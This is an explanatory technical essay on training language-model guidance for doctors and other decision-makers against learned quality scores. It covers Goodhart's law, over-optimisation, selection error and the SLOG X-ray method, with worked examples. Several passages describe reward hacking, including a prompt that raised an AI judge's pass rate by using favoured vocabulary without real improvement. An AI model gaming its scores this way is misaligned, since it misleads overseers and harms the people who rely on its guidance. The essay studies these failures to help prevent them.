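# Does guidance optimised against a learned quality score improve real decisions?

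## What is optimised and what is wanted

Decision-support software gives people information but leaves the decision to them. In newer systems, a language model (the generator) writes that information as prose (the guidance), such as a description of a medical scan or a list of things to check in a suspicious document. Developers would like to train generators so that readers make better decisions. But training needs a measure of success for every text the generator tries, often tens of thousands of them, and nobody can test each one on enough readers. One alternative is to train a second model, the surrogate, to estimate how good the resulting decision will be. Developers then train the generator to raise that estimate, which can happen without the decisions improving.

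### From an X-ray to a diagnosis

A doctor deciding whether a patient has pneumonia looks at a chest X-ray and reads a paragraph written by a model, which reports a slightly enlarged heart, possible fluid at the base of the left lung and no fractures. Hospitals already work in roughly this way. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists in a 12-hospital system who could edit a machine-written draft instead of dictating a report from scratch. Across the 11,980 readings with a draft, documentation took 15.5% less time. Other radiologists rated a sample of reports without knowing which ones had started from a draft, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Improving the quality of readings is a separate aim, and a generator needs separate training for it.

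Such training has to improve a chain of steps. A system gives guidance on a case, such as an X-ray, a person uses the guidance to make a decision, and the decision is compared with the correct answer. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues built a system of this kind for X-rays in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models* (2024). They express the comparison as a rating between 0 and 1 for each condition the doctor has to judge. The rating can come from a gold-standard diagnosis or from a second expert.

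Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole chain as one formula. Let x be the case, y the correct answer, e the guidance and a the decision:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P_H(\cdot \mid x,e)}\,[\,U(a,y)\,]$$

The formula averages over cases, the guidance that a generator with parameters θ would write for each case, and the decisions that readers would make with that guidance. The decisions follow a distribution, P_H, because readers differ. For example, seventy in a hundred might say "pneumonia" and thirty might not. If U is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, J is decision accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct.

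Nobody can compute P_H, and sampling from it is slow. Shu and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether short social-media posts came from a person or an AI system, with a few hints beside each post ("Look for..."). Collecting 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people took four months. Their training run then generated eight candidate sets of hints for each of about 1,130 posts and went through the posts three times, producing about 27,000 sets in total. Testing each set on four readers would have required more than 100,000 further decisions, and training would have had to pause until they were collected.

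The other obstacle is mathematical. Neural networks mostly learn by gradient descent, in which software calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the final result, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves it. The calculation runs backwards through each step between parameter and result, so each step needs a formula with a slope. A doctor's judgement has no such formula, and Banerjee and colleagues describe it as not differentiable. Reinforcement learning does not need the slope. The generator writes several versions, each version receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. But every version still needs a score, so the cost remains.

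### A model in place of the reader

A surrogate removes both obstacles. Researchers first collect a modest set of examples, each with a case, a piece of guidance and a rating q of the decision that followed. They fit the surrogate to predict the rating, usually by minimising cross-entropy, which for a single prediction q̂ is

$$-\,[\,q \log \hat q + (1-q)\log(1-\hat q)\,]$$

If the decision was right (q = 1), the penalty is small when the surrogate gave a high probability that it was right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. After fitting the surrogate, the researchers freeze its parameters and train the generator. For each new case, the generator writes guidance, the surrogate scores it, and training adjusts the generator to raise the score. This stage involves no people and no new ratings.

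Developers rarely optimise the score alone. Banerjee and colleagues minimise the generator's error in reproducing real radiology reports minus λ times the average score, where λ sets how much the score counts. Shu and colleagues subtract from the score a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, here the model they started from. Both additions keep the guidance near text that made sense before training began. They are needed because freezing the surrogate also preserves its mistakes. If an odd phrase gets an undeserved high score, it keeps that score throughout training, and the generator can learn to use it at any point.

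### Four numbers that can come apart

Researchers who report that trained guidance works may base that claim on the learned quality score, the accuracy of a simulated decision-maker, the accuracy of real people, or what eventually happened to the patient.

The score is only an estimate attached to a text. When the surrogate produces it, nobody has decided anything.

A simulated decision-maker is a model that takes the person's place, reads the case and the guidance, and picks an answer that researchers can mark right or wrong. It is cheap to run and repeatable, and Banerjee and colleagues used one in place of the doctor for most of their tests. But it may not respond to guidance as a person would. Shu and colleagues prompted a language model to judge the same posts as their volunteers, with the same untrained hints. The model was right 76.4% of the time and the volunteers 51.3%. Half the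 posts were AI-written, so guessing would get 50%. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI-written text. If so, a hint that is useless to a person would barely lower the model's accuracy, and researchers could learn little about the hint from that accuracy.

(The surrogate and the simulated decision-maker are sometimes one network. In Shu and colleagues' system the surrogate predicts what share of readers will give each answer, and the score is derived from the share it assigns to the correct one.)

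The training is meant to make real people's decisions more accurate. Shu and colleagues trained hints against a surrogate, which predicted that readers of those hints would be right 71.2% of the time. The people who read them were right 63.7% of the time.

Better decisions are meant to produce better outcomes, but an improvement in outcomes is harder to detect. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without advice from a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found more appropriate diagnoses in the group with advice (adjusted odds ratio 1.74, where 1 would mean no difference) and more appropriate treatment plans (1.71). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in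 the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08, which is consistent with a modest benefit or with none. Many things besides the consultation affect whether a patient recovers. Simulations suggest that detecting a modest effect on rarer events, such as death or hospital admission, would require more than 100,000 patients. Collecting outcomes on that scale to train a model is impractical. Decision accuracy is also a proxy for outcomes, though a much closer one than the learned quality score.

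### How a surrogate goes wrong

A surrogate can learn the wrong target before the generator writes anything, and that target is usually approval. People can say which of two explanations they prefer far faster than they can make decisions with both, so developers often build an approval reward, a surrogate trained on what people prefer or accept. Shu and colleagues trained one generator this way as a comparison. As intended, people preferred its hints to untrained ones in 62.2% of 550 comparisons. But people who used its hints to judge posts were right only 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.7% for hints trained on recorded human decisions.

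A machine's decisions are also the wrong target. The same researchers repeated their procedure using a language model's decisions instead of people's, and accuracy among real readers came to 55.1%. The X-ray system also relies on a machine's decisions, since its surrogate learned to predict when a classifier, not a doctor, would reach the right diagnosis. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cases where models raise their training reward without doing the intended task, says more generally that a reward built from AI judges' verdicts inherits the judges' blind spots. More data of the same sort does not help, because it can only improve the prediction of approval, which is still the wrong target.

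A surrogate can also learn the right target and then fail on texts unlike those it learned from. It has to learn from guidance that exists before the generator is trained, and that training changes the guidance. According to Wang and colleagues, high scores usually go along with real quality early on, but strong optimisation then moves the generator towards outputs that the surrogate's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, adds that this breakdown may not show at all under weak optimisation. A short trial run can therefore look healthy. Shu and colleagues' figures fit this account. Their surrogate, fitted to decisions about untrained hints, overestimated accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for the hints trained against it. For hints trained on a language model's decisions, and so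 never optimised against this surrogate, predicted and actual accuracy were both 55.1%. New data can help with this kind of error, provided it consists of human decisions made with the new texts.

Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising score still brings better decisions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tracks it in language models as the gap between a learned score and a trusted one.

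### Counting right decisions

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, misleads when conditions are rare. For one condition, each decision is a true positive (TP) if the reader correctly says "present", a false positive (FP) if the reader wrongly says "present", a true negative (TN) if the reader correctly says "absent", or a false negative (FN) if the reader wrongly says "absent". Precision is the share of "present" calls that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of real cases that the reader finds, TP/(TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). It stays close to the lower of the two, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall.

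The counts in the first and fourth rows below come from a lung specialist who judged 55 machine-written X-ray descriptions for Banerjee and colleagues. The other rows show the counts a reader would get by giving the same answer in all 55 cases.

| Reader and condition | TP | FP | TN | FN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, enlarged heart | 8 | 17 | 28 | 2 | 65.5% | 32.0% | 80.0% | 45.7% |
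| Always "absent", enlarged heart | 0 | 0 | 45 | 10 | 81.8% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Always "present", enlarged heart | 10 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Specialist, lung lesion | 1 | 13 | 39 | 2 | 72.7% | 7.1% | 33.3% | 11.8% |
| Always "absent", lung lesion | 0 | 0 | 52 | 3 | 94.5% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

The specialist found eight of the ten enlarged hearts but still has a much lower plain accuracy than a reader who always answers "absent" without looking. For lung lesions, which only three of the 55 patients had, always answering "absent" scores almost 95%. A surrogate that learned to predict plain accuracy would give high scores to guidance that discourages readers from making rare diagnoses. F1 corrects for this by leaving out true negatives, but as a result it favours positive answers. A reader who calls every heart enlarged gets 30.8%, while one who calls none enlarged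 gets zero. F1 can therefore rise partly because readers have become quicker to say "present", so it is worth checking the false positives before crediting the guidance. When the classes are equal in size, as with Shu and colleagues' posts, always giving the same answer scores exactly 50%, and plain accuracy works well enough.

### The evidence that would answer the question

The most direct test randomly assigns people to read optimised or unoptimised guidance on the same cases, and records the surrogate's score for every text they read. Random assignment makes it less likely that a difference in readers' skill is mistaken for an effect of the guidance. The cases must be new to both the surrogate and the generator. Researchers can then measure transfer, the extent to which a gain in score appears as a gain in decision accuracy. Without the scores, they could learn whether the guidance helps,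 but not whether to trust a further rise in score as a sign of better decisions. It also helps to include a group with no guidance, because optimised guidance might beat unoptimised guidance and still be no better than the X-ray alone.

Shu and colleagues came close to this design. They randomly assigned 1,277 people to seven conditions, not all open at the same time, and tested them on 678 posts held out of training. They compared scores with real decisions only for the trained generators, so the closest baseline is the generator trained on a language model's decisions. When the hints came from the generator trained on human decisions instead, the surrogate's score was 16.1 points higher (71.2% against 55.1%), and readers' accuracy was 8.6 points higher (63.7% against 55.1%). The surrogate ranked the two sets of hints correctly but overestimated the improvement by a factor of nearly two.

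## When a higher score implies better decisions

An overestimate like the one in Shu and colleagues' study can arise even when the surrogate has no systematic fault, because choosing the highest-scoring text tends to favour texts whose scores are too high by chance. In that case, a higher score still means better decisions, but the improvement is smaller than predicted. If a few bad texts get very high scores, however, or if the surrogate's errors are larger for poor guidance, optimisation can leave readers worse off than no optimisation.

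### Selection error

The simplest way to optimise against a surrogate is best-of-n, in which the generator writes n texts for a case and software keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each text has a true quality Q, the decision accuracy it would produce, and a score S = Q + Z, where Z is a random error unrelated to Q. Suppose also that Q and Z are normally distributed and that both are measured in standard deviations of Q.

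A text with a very high score probably has above-average quality and a favourable error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the expected split:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(s-\mathbb{E}[S]\bigr)$$

If quality and error have equal variance, on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. With each variance set to 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the text selected by best-of-16 scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average, and its true quality is about 1.25 above average. With best-of-64, the figures are about 3.31 and 1.66. Sampling more texts widens the gap between score and true quality but does not lower average quality.

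Some scoring errors cause no shortfall. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a surrogate which overrates every text by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selection picks the same text as it would with perfect scores.

Averaging several surrogates reduces selection error. If four surrogates make independent errors, averaging them cuts the error variance to a quarter. The share of the gain that is real rises from 50% to 80%, and best-of-16 improves true quality by 1.58 instead of 1.25 (perfect scores would give 1.77). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, in general, training against the average of unbiased surrogates approaches the quality that training on the truth would reach, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of surrogates.

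The same paper explains that real ensembles fall short because developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, so the members tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging preserves. If half of the error variance in the example is common to every surrogate, no number of surrogates can raise the true gain from best-of-16 above 1.44. Surrogates of guidance can share mistakes even when they start from different base models. If developers fit them all to the same readers' decisions about the same texts, they share the gaps in that data.

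### How quality falls while the score rises

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. For one case, a generator can write only three texts:

| Text | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. The score looks good before optimisation. It correctly ranks A above B, and its correlation with true quality is 0.88 across the texts the generator writes. It badly overrates only one text in fifty.

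Gans uses the example to analyse training with a KL penalty, but best-of-n is easier to follow. C has the highest score, so it wins whenever it appears among the n texts. The chance that it never appears is 0.98ⁿ, so C wins with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if all n texts are B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. A wins the rest of the time, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. For n = 4, these formulas give 0.0776 for C, 0.0576 for B and 0.8647 for A, and the expected true quality is

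$$0.8647 \times 0.9 + 0.0576 \times 0.6 + 0.0776 \times 0.4 \approx 0.844$$

The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| n | A wins | B wins | C wins | Expected score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.274 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.635 | 0.537 |

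At first, extra samples mostly replace B with A, which raises quality by 0.3 each time. By n = 4 little of B is left to replace, so further samples mainly replace A with C, which lowers quality by 0.5 each time. Quality peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 onwards it is lower than with no selection. The score keeps rising throughout, though more and more slowly, so a developer who watched only the score would see continued progress.

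### The 2022 experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper by three OpenAI researchers, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used the gold model's scores to label the better text in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained surrogates of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimised a generator against each surrogate and tracked the gold score.

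They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator π and the original π₀:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two generators are identical. It grows as the new one favours texts that the old one rarely wrote. For best-of-n the researchers took it to be log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

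$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Both differ between methods. Under the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. This curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and also fit the data at n = 60,000. Larger surrogates had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, surrogates of every size did little better than chance.

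The kind of selection error described above cannot produce these curves, because it never lowers quality. The researchers attributed them mainly to texts unlike those in the surrogate's training data. For example, a surrogate might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" showed that over-optimisation can follow a regular pattern, but its experiments involved no readers or decisions. Its curves track one GPT-3 model's scores as a generator trains against other GPT-3 models, which may score text in similar ways. The design also leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody can use α and β, the coefficients fitted to those curves, to predict when guidance will start to mislead doctors.

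### Keeping the generator close to its starting point

If quality falls at large d, a KL penalty can help by keeping d small. In Gans's example, training with a penalty of weight w makes each text's probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/w). True quality is 0.824 at w = 0.1, reaches its maximum of 0.862 near w = 0.035, and falls to 0.784 at w = 0.01 and 0.555 at w = 0.005. A well-chosen penalty therefore beats best-of-4. But the expected score keeps rising as w shrinks, so it cannot be used to choose the weight.

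How much the penalty helps varies between experiments. In the 2022 study, the gold score depended only on the generator's distance d. The penalty made training settle sooner and otherwise had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warned that the result might be sensitive to their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at all of them. The penalty worked reasonably well in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), but penalising the size of the gradient worked better, most clearly when the surrogate was weak.

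The penalty can also make a model worse. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had been reducing the share of answers that passed an automatic check but were wrong. A stronger penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of answers, and accuracy dropped from 0.978 to 0.821. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference model during an initial stage of training on fixed data can make reward hacking worse when the model later trains on its own new outputs.

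These results are less surprising because the distance a generator moves does not determine the harm it does. Wahi argues that a generator can move far without doing harm in directions where the surrogate is accurate, or move slightly and reach texts that the surrogate scores wrongly. In one system he describes, a rewritten prompt raised the pass rate from an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. In the extreme case described in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), a small fraction of texts can have enormous scores. A generator can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by moving a tiny amount of probability onto those texts. The paper shows that, for a broad class of score distributions,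 this cannot happen when distance is measured by Rényi divergence instead. A surrogate that predicts the probability of a correct decision also avoids this extreme, because its score cannot exceed 1, but quality still collapses in Gans's example, where the scores are also below 1.

A penalty can instead target texts for which the surrogate's scores are uncertain. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises new texts whose internal representations in the surrogate are unusual compared with those of texts from before optimisation. This is closer to the actual problem than penalising distance between generators, although a surrogate's scores can also be wrong for familiar-looking texts.

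### Large errors and the turning point

Best-of-n depends on a small part of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise. Let m(u) be the average true quality of texts at percentile u of the scores, with u running from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the selected text is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 m(u)\, n\,u^{\,n-1}\,du$$

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is concentrated near u = 1. With n = 64, nearly half of the selected texts come from the top 1% of scores. A surrogate can therefore be accurate on average and still fail on the high-scoring texts that selection favours. Expected quality can fall as n grows only if m(u) decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring texts are worse than lower-scoring ones.

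Whether that happens at the top depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

| Errors in the score | True quality of the very highest-scoring texts | Effect of raising n |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the best possible | Quality keeps rising |
| Laplace (probability falls exponentially) | Settles between average and best | Quality levels off |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to average | Quality rises, then falls back |
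| Normal, but most variable for poor texts | Can end below average | Quality can fall below random choice |

A very high score comes from high quality, a large error or both. When errors are normally distributed, each further unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before, so extreme scores increasingly point to high quality. When errors are heavy-tailed, a huge error is barely rarer than a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score carries almost no information about the text. The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to guidance, since a surrogate may well be least reliable on strange, unhelpful texts. In the simulations of this case, selection did worse than random choice, even in one setup where the surrogate ranked pairs of texts correctly 83% of the time.

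*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the decline begins when texts are simply right or wrong. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores. Right answers score higher on average, by an amount a, but wrong answers vary more, with a standard deviation larger by b. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at roughly

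$$n^\star = e^{\,a^2/(2b^2)}$$

With a = 1, n* is about 7 if b is 0.5 and about 3,000 if b is 0.25, so a small mistake in estimating the spread would make the formula useless as a safety limit.

In the position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further and argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. For a narrow task, though, developers can look for the breaking point directly if they have texts with known outcomes. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. All six involved writing code, rather than mathematics, science, general knowledge or following instructions. Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to choose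 a limit on n and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points in those six combinations and by 0.85 points overall.

This is fairly good news for moderate selection, but it comes from tasks with answers that software can check, and it applies only to the range tested. Simulations with one heavy-tailed error distribution showed no decline up to n = 512, although the theory implies that a decline must eventually occur at larger n.

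### Stopping on real decisions

The equivalent safeguard during training is to test the generator periodically on something other than the surrogate, and to stop when the results get worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) identifies reward hacking in counselling replies and stories when the score on a separate benchmark falls while the surrogate's score still rises. The surrogates in that paper predict the preferences of clinical psychologists or readers.

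Training statistics are a poor substitute for outside tests when deciding whether to stop training. In *EvalStop* (2026), training loss levelled off at similar points in healthy and over-optimised runs, so only about 52% of the stops triggered by a rule based on it were correct. Outside tests did much better, but they had to be frequent. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, whereas testing after every 30% saved less than 1% because it caught the problem too late.

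Frequent testing is practical with an automatic benchmark, but with people it requires a very large number of decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 55% at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 1,500 independent decisions at each of the two checkpoints. Twenty checks during one training run would take 30,000 decisions, more than Shu and colleagues collected in four months. A developer can instead test less often or accept detecting only large falls. Choosing the best checkpoint also introduces selection error again. The checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy probably benefited from chance differences between readers, so an unbiased estimate of its accuracy needs a new group of readers.

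### How far a set of ratings can take a generator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement any method could extract from a given amount of data. In their model, true quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of M comparisons between pairs of texts. The average gain in true quality is at most

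$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the permitted KL divergence from the original generator, and p is the share of all possible texts that are relevant to a given case. When K is small, it sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the data set the limit, and increasing K further cannot raise it. A developer should therefore increase K as the data grow, but only logarithmically.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They trained much smaller surrogates on the labels and recorded the largest true gain each achieved with n up to 8,192. For the smallest surrogates, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. If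 gains are proportional to √(log M), then 500 times as many comparisons raise them by only about 40%, and doubling a set of 20,000 raises them by about 3%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law on human preferences, and recorded decisions differ from both human preferences and the gold model's labels.

The theory assumes that researchers choose comparisons without knowing anything about the quality of the texts. New ratings of optimised texts break that assumption, which is why they can improve a surrogate more than the same number of ratings of ordinary output. In Gans's example, 100 ratings of the generator's ordinary output include about two of text C. After best-of-64 selection, 100 ratings include about 73 of C, and a surrogate fitted to them would quickly learn to give C a low score. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025)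 argues more generally that a fixed data set limits learning to the texts it covers, so efficient training needs ratings of what the current generator writes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a prediction of the benefit. If developers divide a training run of total distance d into k equal rounds, and fit a new surrogate to fresh ratings in each, the final gold score rises by

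$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

on the assumption that α and β stay constant from round to round. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The extra rounds reduce only the loss described by β. Selection error, which affects α, remains.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports largely consistent results. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the surrogates became more accurate, and the improvements became smaller. Restarting each round from the original generator was reliable but limited how far training could go, while generators started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. For guidance, where every round needs new readers, these results favour collecting the first new decisions early, before heavy optimisation.

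### When every small step helps

All of these results concern the outcome of a whole search or training run. Shen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?*, asks about a single training step. Let L be the surrogate loss, which for guidance is minus the average score, and let D be minus the decision accuracy. Training lowers L in the hope of lowering D. One training example with gradient g changes the model's parameters by −ηg, where η is the step size. Call the resulting improvement in the surrogate Λ and the improvement in decisions U. For any exchange rate c ≥ 0 between the two,

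$$|U - c\Lambda| \le \eta\,\|g_D - c\,g_L\|\,\|g\| + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,(\beta_D + c\,\beta_L)\,\|g\|^2$$

The vectors g_L and g_D are the gradients of L and D with respect to the trainable parameters, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term on the right measures how much the two gradients differ after the best rescaling. The second accounts for curvature, where β_L and β_D (unrelated to the β in the 2022 curves) limit how quickly each gradient can change. As the step size η decreases, the second term shrinks with η², but the first term and the improvement itself shrink only in proportion to η. Smaller steps therefore do not fix gradients that point in different directions.

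Shen derives from this that, ignoring curvature, every step that improves the surrogate also improves decisions if and only if g_D = c g_L for some c > 0, meaning that the two gradients point the same way. A step improves the surrogate when it is within 90 degrees of the surrogate's direction of steepest improvement, and it improves decisions when it is within 90 degrees of the direction that improves them most steeply. Unless these two directions coincide, some steps improve the surrogate but make decisions worse. If the directions are 45 degrees apart, this happens for a quarter of randomly chosen steps that improve the surrogate.

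The condition is strict because it covers every possible step. A much weaker condition is enough for a step along the surrogate's own gradient. If the step is small enough, it improves decisions as long as the angle between that gradient and g_D is below 90 degrees, though the benefit shrinks as the angle grows. If training includes another term, such as Banerjee and colleagues' penalty for errors in reproducing real reports, the relevant angle is between g_D and the gradient of the combined loss.

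Shen first tested the theory in a simple grid game, where he could calculate both gradients exactly. As he replaced good demonstrations with misleading ones, the cosine of the angle between the gradients fell from 0.96 to −0.69 (1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions). With good demonstrations, the examples that improved the surrogate most were also the best for decisions (rank correlation 0.97), but with misleading ones they tended to be worse for decisions (−0.57).

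The second test used a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and multiple-choice mathematics problems. The surrogate loss measured how well the model predicted written solutions, and the decision measure was the probability it gave to the correct option. Even with uncorrupted data, the cosine between the two gradients was only 0.074, an angle of about 86 degrees. A small step along the surrogate's gradient would therefore give about 7% of the benefit of an equal step along the decision gradient. When Shen corrupted the answer labels in the surrogate's data, the cosine dropped to −0.605. In all five runs, he found a step that improved the surrogate loss but made decisions worse on held-out problems.

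Here the model made the decisions itself, with no reader in between, so the angles are weak evidence about guidance. The theory is also local, and in the language-model test, effects outside the first-order calculation were about as large as the predicted change after 50 steps. It also doesn't cover data that change with the generator's output, as they usually do when guidance is trained by reinforcement learning.

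Training fewer parameters can only reduce the disagreement between the gradients, because it removes directions in which they could differ. It also limits what the model can learn. As Shen trained more of the language model's layers, the disagreement rose from 0.30 to 2.12, but training the most layers still gave the best decisions in all five runs. Measuring the disagreement for guidance would require real decisions about the generator's current texts, which are the costly data the surrogate was meant to replace.

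## SLOG: training X-ray descriptions against predicted diagnostic accuracy

SLOG, the method used to train Banerjee and colleagues' X-ray system, uses no real decisions in training because a classifier takes the doctor's place. According to the latest version of the paper, from March 2026, SLOG produced higher scores and more accurate diagnoses than ordinary fine-tuning in all four comparisons. But larger gains in score did not correspond to larger gains in accuracy, and in the X-ray tests, software probably extracted the diagnoses from text.

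### Guiding instead of deferring

Systems that divide decisions between a person and a machine often use learning to defer, in which a model decides the cases it rates as safe and passes the rest to an expert. In their 2023 workshop paper *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini object to both parts of this arrangement. An expert who should be checking the machine's answers may simply accept them, because people tend to stick with the first answer they see (anchoring bias). The expert also gets no help with the cases the machine passes on, which are often the hardest.

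Their alternative is learning to guide, in which the machine describes what matters in every case and the person makes every decision. The workshop paper concludes that this prevents over-reliance on the machine's decisions, since the machine no longer makes any. That seems too strong, because a description that mentions "mild pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) is nearly a diagnosis, and a busy doctor could accept it as uncritically as a machine's decision.

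Learning to guide also demands more effort from the doctor, who has to think through every case. Banerjee and colleagues accept the extra effort where mistakes are serious and the law increasingly requires human control. They also warn that someone could use the same method to steer people towards decisions that serve an undisclosed third party. This would require changing only the ratings used in training.

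### From captions to guidance

SLOG starts with a captioner, a vision-language model that has already learned to describe images. The X-ray experiments use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays and 227,835 radiology reports. A report usually has a "findings" part, which describes what is visible, and an "impression", which gives the radiologist's opinion of what is wrong. The captioner learns to write findings. SLOG then trains it further to write findings that lead a reader to the diagnoses in the impression.

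The surrogate does not read the description as words. It takes the X-ray x and an embedding z, the list of numbers that represents the description inside the captioner. For each of d conditions, it predicts the rating of the resulting diagnosis. Fitting it means minimising the average cross-entropy over conditions and examples:

$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{surr}}|}\sum_{(x,z,q)\in D_{\text{surr}}}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{CE}\bigl(q_i,\;s(x,z)_i\bigr)$$

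Here D_surr is the set of rated examples, q_i is the actual rating for condition i, and s(x,z)_i is the surrogate's prediction. For the X-rays, d is 14, covering twelve kinds of abnormality, devices such as tubes, and "no finding".

The surrogate's parameters then stay fixed while the captioner, now the generator, trains on a second loss:

$$\mathrm{CE}(\gamma, D_{\text{train}})\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{|D_{\text{tune}}|}\sum_{(x,z)\in D_{\text{tune}}}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}s(x,z)_i$$

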